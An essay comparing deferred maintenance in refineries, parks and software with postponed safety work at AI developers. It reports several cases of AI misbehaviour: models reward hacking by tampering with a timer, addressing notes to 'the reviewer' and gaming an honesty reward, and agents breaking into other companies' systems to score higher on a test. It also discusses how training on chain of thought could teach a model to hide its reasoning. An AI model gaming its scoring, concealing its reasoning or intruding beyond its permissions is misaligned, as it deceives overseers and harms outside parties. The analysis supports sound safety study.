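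The financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion, about 45 times the $33 million that the refinery saved on safety and compliance in 1999. We can't conclude from this that the cut was a bad bet, because nobody knows whether spending that $33 million would have prevented the explosion. We would also need data on many companies to know how many refineries made similar cuts without an accident.

### Financial pressure and accidents

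In an early test, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to examine whether a less profitable year tended to precede a year with more accidents. Rose used the previous year's profits because accidents cost money, which could make low profits in the same year look like a cause of accidents. Her model assumes that each flight has a small probability of an accident and adjusts for other influences, such as flight length, foreign routes and improvements in technology over time.

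Rose found that when an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was 7.4 percent lower. For an average carrier in the 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise and, taken alone, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both profit and safety.

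The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in the study, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the largest. She suggested that big airlines may raise money more easily, or that regulators may watch them more closely. These explanations matter when applying her result to frontier AI developers, which can raise enormous sums but have no regulator inspecting them as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects airlines.

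Later research suggests that safety does not rise steadily with profit. A study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). Similarly, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that workplace injury rates were higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A likely reason is that skipping some training or an inspection can save enough money to make up a small shortfall, but not a large one.

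Workplace injuries also tend to rise with company debt. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from individual US workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. The effect was slightly larger for injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work for a day.

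Companies with more debt may differ from others in ways that also affect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to injuries. They used a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. In general, injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, though Cohn and Wardlaw could not rule out every other explanation. They also cite an earlier study that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. That study had a small sample and counted violations, but a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

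When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its lenders gain more control over its spending and may add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that ordinary employees become less safe when this happens, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors demand.

So far, it seems that rich companies should be safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, show why this can fail in a boom. They used three decades of price data for 16 metals to study US mines. A mine has no control over the world price of copper, so a price rise is a good test of what sudden demand does to safety. Their model describes the effect of price on accidents as follows:

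dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)(dT/dq)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp)

Here A is the number of accidents, p the price, q the mine's output, T safety training and E safety equipment. When the price rises, the mine digs faster, which directly causes more accidents. It also moves workers from training to digging, which adds to the increase. But the mine can now afford better equipment, which reduces accidents. Whether accidents rise or fall overall depends on whether the better equipment prevents more of them than the faster digging and reduced training cause, so the total effect had to be measured.

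In the mining data, the pressure to produce had the larger effect. A 1 percent rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13 percent more violations of safety rules. Some owners also had a second mine that produced a different metal. When the price of that metal rose, the owner had more cash, but digging at the first mine was no more profitable than before, and injuries there fell. More money improved safety as long as an hour spent on safety did not also become more expensive.

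This result is the most useful of the group for frontier AI in 2026, when demand is booming. A developer with plenty of cash may still cut its testing short, because the boom also increases the revenue it would forgo while testing.

### Safety work that needs people and safety work that needs compute

Compute is a frontier developer's largest expense, but staff are also expensive. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4, and computing hardware for most of the rest. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development. Both estimates predate the 2026 boom, and staff have probably become a smaller share of the total since.

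Some safety work, such as having experts review a model's answers and deciding whether the results are good enough for a launch, mainly needs people and time. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on human evaluators for GPT-4o, which is very little beside a compute bill in the billions. Postponing this kind of work saves hardly any money, but it lets the developer launch earlier.

Other safety work competes with products for compute. A large evaluation may run many copies of a model for hours on the same task, since a single attempt reveals little about how often the model misbehaves. Safeguards that check every request are a continuing expense that grows with the number of users. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a set of classifiers designed to block requests about dangerous weapons added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run its model. In January 2026 it described a new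 version that added about 1 percent. If a company spent $10 billion a year answering users, the older classifiers would add about $2.4 billion a year and the newer ones about $100 million. A company that postponed installing the older version would therefore save money every year until it did so, much as a building owner does by postponing repairs.

Research into controlling future models also needs compute. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning systems far more capable than humans, and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because OpenAI was buying compute quickly, that amount would become a much smaller share of its total.

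Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that the team had never come close to receiving its 20 percent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that month that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

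The promise ran for four years, so OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that most of the compute was still to come. But it had published no timetable, and it appears never to have published how much it delivered. If the reporting is right, this was an ordinary deferral, in which OpenAI named the work and the resources for it, then used the resources for something else.

### The price of a four-week delay

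Delaying a launch can cost a developer far more than the testing done during the delay. Suppose that a developer's annual run rate, its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, is $65 billion, and that a new model would add 1 percent to it. The model would bring in $650 million a year, or $12.5 million a week. A four-week delay would therefore lose the developer $50 million in revenue. Employing 50 testers for those four weeks, at $5,000 each per week, would cost $1 million, one-fiftieth of the lost revenue.

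The real loss could be smaller, because only part of revenue is profit and some customers would buy the model a month later. It could also be larger, because a competitor might launch first and sign customers to long contracts. But the assumptions would have to be very wrong to change the result. Even if the model added only 0.1 percent to revenue, the delay would cost five times as much as the testers.

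Refineries have a similar problem, because a unit shut for repairs earns nothing. In 2004, a year before the explosion, workers at Texas City found a thinning pipe near the end of a shutdown. Repairing it would have delayed the restart. They left it, and it caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. BP's investigators wrote of "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". Pre-launch testing of an AI model is more like this kind of shutdown than like routine maintenance, where postponing saves the owner the price of the work itself. A bigger testing budget will therefore help only if it shortens the wait, for instance by paying for more testers to work in parallel or for tests to start earlier in training.

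Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. The four weeks cost $51 million in all. If a serious failure would do $5 billion worth of harm, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that failure by at least about one percentage point. The cost is fairly easy to estimate before a launch, but the reduction in probability is harder to estimate.

### Compute commitments and debt

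Developers often reserve compute years in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. It expected to end that year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was giving investors a lower figure of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Paying either sum depended on revenue the company did not yet have.

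A fixed bill makes it harder for a company to do without the revenue it loses to a delay, although it does not increase the loss. Suppose that a developer owes its suppliers $26 billion a year. It owes them $2 billion over any four weeks, whether or not it launches a model, and the delay still costs the same $50 million in revenue. A company with no debts can absorb a poor month fairly easily, but one with large payments due may have to borrow more, possibly from lenders who question the delay. The findings on debt and injuries suggest that safety spending falls in such conditions. A pause in training has a more direct cost, because the company is paying for machines that may stand idle.

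Reports from 2026 describe this kind of pressure at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that both companies filed confidentially in June to go public, and that they have been competing with each other while paying ever more for compute. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, writes that the companies have to keep releasing better models to justify valuations in the trillions and stop customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. She cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years.

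All of this shows a strong motive to cut tests short, but not that a particular payment caused a particular test to be cut short. Employees of the companies say they feel that motive. More than 1,200 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, acknowledging that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The pressure could also increase once the companies go public, because analysts would then publish forecasts of their profits. Caskey and Ozel found the most injuries at companies that only just met such forecasts.

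According to the Hindustan Times, some sceptics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic have financial reasons for wanting to postpone their share sales, and that safety is a respectable excuse. If so, such incentives could sometimes favour delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 while preparing to sell shares, which is the strongest evidence that financial pressure doesn't explain everything. According to Axios, Altman said the breach of Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions must have been expensive, so the companies evidently can put safety ahead of speed. But by then both had learned that their models had broken into other companies' systems, so they were weighing a known loss of revenue against harm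 that had already happened. BP also spent more on its refinery after things had broken. The pauses don't show whether a developer would accept a long delay when nothing has yet gone wrong, which is a harder test.

### Who bears the loss

BP lost a great deal of money in the Texas City refinery explosion, but the blast also killed workers and put nearby residents at risk, though they had no say in the refinery's maintenance budget. It damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away, and the authorities told 43,000 residents to stay indoors. The federal safety regulator fined BP $21 million, which was its largest fine up to that time and equal to a little over a week of the refinery's 2004 profit.

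A company has more reason to be careful when the people at risk can cost it money. Workers may demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, and passengers can avoid an airline with a poor record. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value fell by 6.1 percent for each standard deviation rise in its injury rate, though other differences between companies may explain part of that. These responses depend on people knowing about the danger. Rose notes that an airline may invest too little in safety if it knows more about its own risks than its passengers and insurers do.

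Users of an AI model are in roughly the position of those passengers. They can switch to another model, but they cannot easily see which tests a developer skipped. People who do not use the model have even less influence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a test, and neither company had to be an OpenAI customer to become a victim. A bystander cannot ask for a discount to cover the risk or threaten to take its business elsewhere. Its main protection is the law, which usually acts after the harm.

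Suppose the extra testing during the four-week delay would cut the probability of the $5 billion failure by three percentage points. It would then prevent an expected $150 million of harm, almost three times its $51 million cost. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm and others the rest, the testing would save the developer an expected $30 million. That is less than the testing costs, so launching on time would be the better choice for a company that considered only its own finances.

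Liability is supposed to make companies pay for the harm they do to others. Mills reports that people who are optimistic about AI safety, including President Trump, say the prospect of civil or criminal liability gives companies a reason to make safe products. Limited liability weakens this incentive for the worst accidents. Shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but creditors and victims generally cannot pursue the shareholders' other assets. If a company with $10 billion in assets does $50 billion worth of harm, its shareholders lose their stake, and the victims or taxpayers are left with at least $40 billion of the harm. The shareholders would therefore gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the harm from $50 billion to $20 billion. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

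The problem is worst for companies with little to lose. Rose mentions limited liability as one possible reason why airlines in financial trouble have more accidents, although she could not tell from her data whether the cause was limited liability or simply a shortage of money. Even a developer worth a trillion dollars could have far less than that left to pay victims. Much of its value consists of profits that investors expect in future, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations long before a court awarded damages.

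Victims also have to know whom to sue. According to the Hindustan Times, a group of AI researchers said in September 2026 that they had found evidence that OpenAI agents were behind a cyberattack on a popular software service in May. For about four months, a company seeking compensation for the attack might not have known whom to sue.

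## How a backlog grows when work arrives faster than it is done

Budget cuts and launch dates explain why a manager might put off a particular job. But a backlog can also grow when nobody puts anything off, simply because new work comes in faster than the staff can finish it. The arithmetic is the same for a refinery, a national park and an AI developer:

B(t+1) = (1 + r) × B(t) + A(t) − C(t)

Here B(t) is the backlog at the start of a period, A(t) is the work that falls due during the period, and C(t) is the work that staff complete. The term r is the interest on old work, as a fraction of its cost. B, A and C must be in the same unit.

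Suppose a maintenance shop starts the year with no backlog. Each week 60 tasks arrive and the staff complete 50, so the backlog grows by 10 tasks a week. After 20 weeks, 200 tasks are waiting, even though the staff have been busy the whole time and have completed 1,000.

The waiting time grows too. If the staff take tasks in order of arrival, a task that arrives at the end of week 20 waits about four weeks, because 200 others are ahead of it. After a year, 520 tasks are ahead of a new one and the wait is more than ten weeks. The staff could take urgent tasks first, but they would still leave one task in six undone, and the least urgent might never be done. Leaving a minor task undone, such as fixing a squeaky door, is acceptable, provided that somebody has judged correctly which tasks are urgent.

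### Why a one-off catch-up fails

Suppose the owner now hires contractors, who clear all 200 tasks in a weekend. The shop still receives 60 tasks a week and completes 50, so 20 weeks later it has 200 waiting again. To stop the growth, the owner has to raise capacity to 60 tasks a week or cut arrivals to 50. Without the contractors, either change would keep the backlog at 200. If 60 tasks still arrived each week, the staff would have to complete 70 a week to clear that backlog in 20 weeks, and 60 a week after that.

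If delay makes the work more expensive, the backlog grows even when the owner completes work as fast as it arrives. The backlog stays level only when C = A + rB, where C is the work completed each period, A is the new work, B is the existing backlog, and r is the rate at which delay raises the backlog's cost. An owner with a $200 million backlog that becomes 1 percent more expensive each quarter, and $60 million of new work a quarter, has to complete $62 million of work that quarter to keep the backlog level. How large r is for AI safety work is a separate question.

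### The backlog in US national parks and federal buildings

The maintenance backlog for US federal buildings grew from $170 billion in 2017 to $370 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. Much of it belongs to the Defense Department, whose backlog rose from $137 billion in 2020 to $285 billion in 2025, according to GAO figures reported by the military news site Task & Purpose.

The National Park Service's estimates of its smaller backlog show how hard such growth is to interpret. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *National Park Service Deferred Maintenance* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

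| Fiscal year | Backlog in that year's dollars (billions) | Backlog in 2025 dollars (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11.3 | 17.0 |
| 2017 | 11.6 | 16.9 |
| 2018 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| 2019 | 13.1 | 17.7 |
| 2020 | 14.9 | 19.6 |
| 2021 | 23.7 | 29.7 |
| 2022 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| 2023 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| 2024 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| 2025 | 24.2 | 24.2 |

The Park Service's backlog more than doubled in nine years, but after adjusting for inflation it grew by 43 percent. Some of that growth came from changes in method. In 2021 the Park Service began adding 35 percent to its estimates for everything except roads and other transport assets, to cover costs such as design and project management. This accounted for about $3.7 billion of that year's increase of almost $9 billion, but it did not reflect any further deterioration.

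From 2021 to 2025, Congress gave the Park Service $1.33 billion a year through a special fund for overdue projects, or $6.65 billion in all. The Park Service expects the finished projects to deal with $4.7 billion of the backlog. After inflation, the backlog fell from $29.7 billion to $24.2 billion over those years. But nearly all of the fall came between 2021 and 2022, when the Park Service also changed its estimation method again, from adding up open work orders to scoring the condition of its assets by eye. Its estimates may also have lagged behind prices, since a new model that took account of recent inflation raised the figure for paved roads by 36 percent the following year.

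The fund probably kept the backlog from growing much, but it did not produce a lasting decline. One likely reason is that regular funding shrank. The two main annual sources of money for overdue work provided 62 percent less in 2026 than in 2020, although the law said the fund should not replace annual budgets. Part of the drop occurred because the Park Service submitted no list of large construction projects for 2026, and Congress funded only one project.

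The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's landlord, estimates in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification* that it needs more than $1.2 billion a year to stop its backlog from growing, and that it receives $620 million on average. A shortfall of $580 million a year would add $2.9 billion in five years. The backlog actually grew by about $3.6 billion, to $6.2 billion, and GSA attributes part of the growth to rising costs and more accurate surveys. The figures fit the equation reasonably well, though GSA is asking for money and so has a reason to stress how little it gets.

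Even a constant budget can pay for less work each year. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2023) found that maintenance funding at four civilian agencies stayed roughly level from 2017 to 2022, while inflation cut what the money could buy by about 26 percent. With that loss, a budget that paid for 50 repairs a week in 2017 would pay for only 37 in 2022.

Spending restrictions and slow approvals can also hold up repairs, even when the money exists. Marroni (2026), in *Federal Real Property*, told Congress that GSA had $10.6 billion in its buildings fund that it was not allowed to spend. GSA must also submit larger projects to Congress for approval, which takes 19 to 24 months on average. A project can therefore wait for approval and then wait again for the repair.

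In CoStar News' *US government property portfolio needs $50 billion in deferred upkeep*, Darian LeBlanc, who directs government services at the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, says that if the $50 billion "rained from the sky today", GSA's buildings would be back where they are in a decade because there is no budget to maintain them. The figure comes from the Public Buildings Reform Board, a panel appointed by Congress, and is far above GSA's own estimate of $6.2 billion. The board does not expect Congress ever to pay for enough repairs, so it wants the government to own far fewer buildings.

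### Anthropic's overloaded review of training environments

The clearest AI example of such a backlog comes from Anthropic. Developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call the task and its scoring program an environment. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking, as o3 did when it tampered with a timer. Anthropic later found that training a model on many flawed environments could lead it to do harm for a high score. Someone therefore has to check each environment and keep checking during training, because the model may find a flaw that the environment's builders missed.

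Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company fell behind on safety work. Anthropic had been building tools to catch bad habits in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had noticed that model's tendency to cheat only late in the process. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

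In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments.

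By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated review could flag a suspicious environment, but a person then had to judge whether something was really wrong. Anthropic says reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. It tries to keep this reasoning out of the scoring because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software that ran its environments. While doing so, it found other problems caused by messy code that had accumulated.

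In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software so that rewards and environments have to meet an agreed specification, while the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

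Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The review missed other flawed environments entirely. The 10 percent figure covers only the problems Anthropic found, so the true share of flawed environments may have been higher.

All of this is Anthropic's own account, published a month after the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. In the same post, Anthropic suggests that its work on environments may have prevented worse incidents, a conclusion it has an obvious interest in. Its admissions about overloaded checks and wrongly dismissed flags are easier to believe because they do not flatter the company. But Anthropic does not say in the post how many environments it had, how many flags were waiting or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot work out the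 size of the backlog.

### A missing check

The accidental training on written reasoning may have had a cause other than the overload. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that the error affected about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a figure taken from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error had already exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

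Redwood Research argues that someone inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error if they knew to look for it. If the error affects 8 percent of episodes, the probability that 100 random episodes include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9 percent. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, the probability would be under 1 percent.

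Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all avoided this mistake. If so, nobody had added the check to the backlog, and hiring more reviewers would not have helped unless somebody had told them what to look for. Redwood Research estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable process. That is little work for a company of Anthropic's size, so a general shortage of staff is not a very convincing explanation.

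Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning to argue that the models were safe, and for this reason does not treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work.

### How closely the case matches a maintenance backlog

The flagged environments match a maintenance backlog more closely than the accidental training does. New environments were the incoming work, and the company's capacity was the number its systems and staff could vet and repair. The postponed work aged because flawed environments stayed in use while they waited for attention. The freeze was like shutting down a refinery for repairs.

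In the equation, a freeze on new work sets A to zero. The maintenance shop with 200 tasks waiting could clear them in four weeks if nothing new arrived, but the backlog would grow back afterwards, just as it did after the contractors left. The changes Anthropic made during the freeze therefore matter more than the freeze itself. With an agreed specification, fewer faulty environments should reach the reviewers, and builders who test their own work add to the company's capacity. Both changes are lasting, but Anthropic has not published figures showing whether its reviews now keep up.

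At the end of August, environments were waiting for review again. Some of the higher-risk ones that Anthropic had paused after the break-ins were still out of use until somebody could review them by hand. This queue was safer than the one in spring because a model cannot learn anything from a paused environment. Certification before reuse has a similar advantage, since it keeps the model from training on environments that nobody has approved. The queue is no shorter, and the company loses time while it waits.

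The wrongly dismissed flags are harder to manage because they make the backlog look smaller than it is. Closing a maintenance work order without doing the job has the same effect. Suppose 5 of the 50 tasks the shop marks complete each week are unfinished. After 20 weeks, its list would show 200 tasks waiting when the true number was 300. Anthropic does not say that reviewers dismissed flags because they were overloaded, though a long queue would make doing so tempting. Reviewers may also have seen too many false alarms, since the company says it wants both more precise monitors and stricter rules for dismissing flags.

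### Why faster development enlarges the backlog

Most maintenance work in a plant or a park comes from assets the owner already has. The Congressional Research Service says the age of the Park Service's infrastructure is a key driver of its maintenance needs, since many of its roads and visitor centres date from the 1930s, 1950s and 1960s. The Department of the Interior's *Deferred Maintenance & Repair* attributes the backlog mostly to decades of underfunding for routine upkeep. New buildings add to the work, but the old ones would still need repairs if the Park Service stopped building.

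At Anthropic, most of the work for reviewers came from new environments, although the messy code that had built up over time was a little like an ageing building. The number of jobs arriving at a plant each week, A, depends on how much the plant owns. It is roughly A = wN, where N is the number of assets and w is the number of repairs each one needs per week. For newly built environments, arrivals depend on how fast the company builds, so A = kP, where P is the number of environments produced per week and k is the number of checks each one needs.

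Suppose a developer produces 60 environments a week, each needing one review, and its reviewers can handle 50. The backlog grows by 10 a week. A year later, better tools let its engineers produce 120 environments a week. The company has also hired reviewers and automated some of their work, so it can now handle 80 reviews a week. The backlog now grows by 40 a week, even though the company completes 60 percent more reviews and nobody has cancelled or rescheduled any.

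In this example, somebody chose the rate of production, though nobody deliberately postponed any individual review. A manager who approves 120 environments a week but has the capacity to review only 80 has in effect put off 40 reviews a week, even if she never sees a list of them. The federal definition of deferred maintenance would cover those reviews.

Automation helps only if it speeds up the step that holds up the rest. If a monitor scans every environment and flags 10 percent, doubling the number of environments also doubles the number of flags people have to judge. A more sensitive monitor may find more real faults but also make the queue longer. Redwood Research warns that human oversight will be spread more thinly as developers hand more of their work to AI systems. Those systems could increase production much faster than a company can train people to judge disputed flags.

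Anthropic saw a similar mismatch in its computer security. By early April it had concluded that "exposure was growing faster than our defenses", partly because it was adding infrastructure too quickly for security to operate at a fixed capacity. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Unlike the Park Service, which cannot stop its roads from ageing, an AI developer can limit the number of environments it builds to what its reviewers can handle. But this would slow development every week, not just during a month-long freeze, and the developer has a reason to avoid it because launching later would lose revenue.

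## Whether postponed safety work becomes more expensive

The word "debt" suggests that a postponed job will cost more later. The backlog equation represents this increase as r, the interest on old work. If r is large, postponing safety work is a bad choice for a developer even when it counts only its own costs. If r is zero or negative, waiting costs the developer nothing or even saves it money, so the case against waiting has to rest on the harm that may occur in the meantime.

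### Why a small repair becomes a replacement

Delaying maintenance on reinforced concrete can turn a small job into a big one. Sound concrete protects the steel bars inside it from rust, but salt and carbon dioxide gradually seep in from the surface. Until they reach the steel, the owner can slow them down by cleaning and coating the concrete. Once the steel starts to rust, it is too late for a coating. *From the Problem of Corrosion to Green Solutions*, a review of corrosion research, explains that rust takes up more space than the original metal. The rust therefore cracks the concrete from inside, and the cracks let in more water. Workers then have to cut out the damaged concrete and replace it. If the rust becomes widespread, the owner may have to demolish and rebuild parts of the structure.

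Wolter Reinold de Sitter put prices on these stages at a 1983 workshop in Copenhagen. Heim's *Costs for Service Life Optimization Part I* quotes his "law of fives", under which a dollar spent on good design and construction equals $5 of early maintenance, $25 of local repairs once the steel has begun to rust, or $125 of renovation when the damage is widespread. De Sitter warned that the figures "must not be taken too exactly". Amusement Logic, a design company that has traced the law to its source, says it is purely approximate and has no mathematical formulation.

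*Experimental Verification of the Model for Estimating the Corrosion Current of Reinforcement* presents de Sitter's law as the formula k = 5^x, where k is the cost and x counts the stages of damage. *Hidden costs to building foundations due to sea level rise* uses the same fivefold ratio, with repair costs of $3,000, $15,000 and $75,000 as corrosion becomes more likely. The researchers assumed these prices, taking the middle one from a home-repair website, so any steep rise in their results comes partly from their assumptions.

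Even an accurate multiplier would not give an interest rate, because it leaves out time. A fivefold rise is about 8.4 percent a year if each of de Sitter's stages lasts 20 years, and about 4.1 percent if each lasts 40. An owner who could earn 7 percent a year on the money, after inflation, should repair early in the first case and wait in the second. The law also describes only structures that decay. Some structures would have stayed sound without the extra dollar of prevention, and the owner saves nothing by spending it on them.

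In *Empirical Study of Surface Deterioration Analysis Based on Random Fields*, researchers used an inspection of 144 concrete panels on a wharf, carried out when the panels were 23 years old. They put 65 panels in the worst grade and predicted that nearly all would reach it within another 20 years if nobody acted. Later repairs would probably cost more per panel, but the researchers wrote that postponing them "may be financially worthwhile" after allowing for inflation, provided the structure does not fail.

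De Sitter's law is therefore more reliable as a claim that delay raises costs than as an estimate of how much. The cost also tends to rise in steps. An owner who waits a year while the steel is still sound pays little extra, but one who waits until it rusts has to pay for a different and much bigger job. For AI safety work, the equivalent would be a point in a model's development after which an easier fix is no longer possible.

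### The claim that late software fixes cost far more

Software engineers have long believed something similar to the law of fives. Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that mistakes become far more expensive to fix as a project goes on, and his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, made the idea famous. His chart, based on large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, showed costs rising as much as a hundredfold before delivery. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that need correcting.

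*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every later citation for the claim led back to Boehm's book or related work. One much-quoted table listed nine studies in support, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples. When Menzies and colleagues surveyed working programmers about eleven supposed laws of software engineering, the programmers agreed with this one most.

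The researchers then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All used the Team Software Process, a method in which programmers log their work to the minute. For each defect, they also recorded the phases in which it was introduced and removed. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects dealt with, so their figures include the time spent finding a defect and checking the repair.

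A typical coding mistake took 10 minutes to resolve in a code review and 13 minutes in a test of the whole system. Mistakes in the requirements took 13 minutes in a requirements review, 10 when programmers tested individual units, and 24 in a system test. The increase was statistically significant in only one comparison. Mistakes from the planning phase took 8 minutes in an early review and three times as long, 24 minutes, in a unit test. The older literature had reported 37- to 250-fold increases.

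These results are good evidence against a universal law that repair times rise rapidly with delay, but weaker evidence that delay has no effect. Repair times varied so much that the tests could have missed a moderate rise. Two of the four researchers worked at the institute that developed the Team Software Process. Teams that choose such a careful method may also be unusually good at containing mistakes. The study doesn't account for how serious each defect was, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple corrections to documentation.

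The most important limit for AI is that the data stop at delivery. A developer that launches a model and finishes the safety work later makes its repairs after delivery, when customers may have built their own products on the model. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases even before delivery, so a strong effect should have appeared in their own data too. They accept that the effect may persist in very large systems and in decisions about basic architecture. Changing the design of an aircraft carrier, for example, would be much harder than changing the software for one of its radar displays.

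### Safety measures during and after pretraining

The closest thing a language model has to basic architecture is what it learns in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Developers usually add most of their safety training afterwards, for instance by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can then change the safety training without repeating pretraining. But *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training added this late can be shallow, in that it may affect only the first few words of a response, and that further training on harmless material can undo it.

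One alternative is to remove dangerous text from the data before pretraining. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They filtered out text that could help somebody make a biological weapon, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

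This advantage matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control who fine-tunes it, so it has less need for a safeguard that survives hostile training. Filtering may also achieve less than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2025, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data cut a model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, a useful but partial reduction.

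Another approach keeps the subject but changes how the text presents it. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful passages to explain why they were harmful and turned the worst ones into examples of polite refusal. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, they reduced the attack success rate on standard safety tests from 38.8 to 8.4 percent.

Maini and colleagues introduced these changes at the start of pretraining. To test whether the timing mattered, Sam and colleagues used the same techniques on models of the same size, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. They gave one model the rewritten text and refusals from the beginning. They trained two others only on safe text at first, adding the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and a fourth only on safe text throughout. All four later received the same ordinary safety training, so the fourth shows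 the effect of filtering the data but leaving active safety training until the end.

The earliest start was not always best. When the models generated text in the usual way, those that began safety training after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were generally the safest. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, a start at about 20 percent gave the best protection. Models still did better with some safety training during pretraining than with none.

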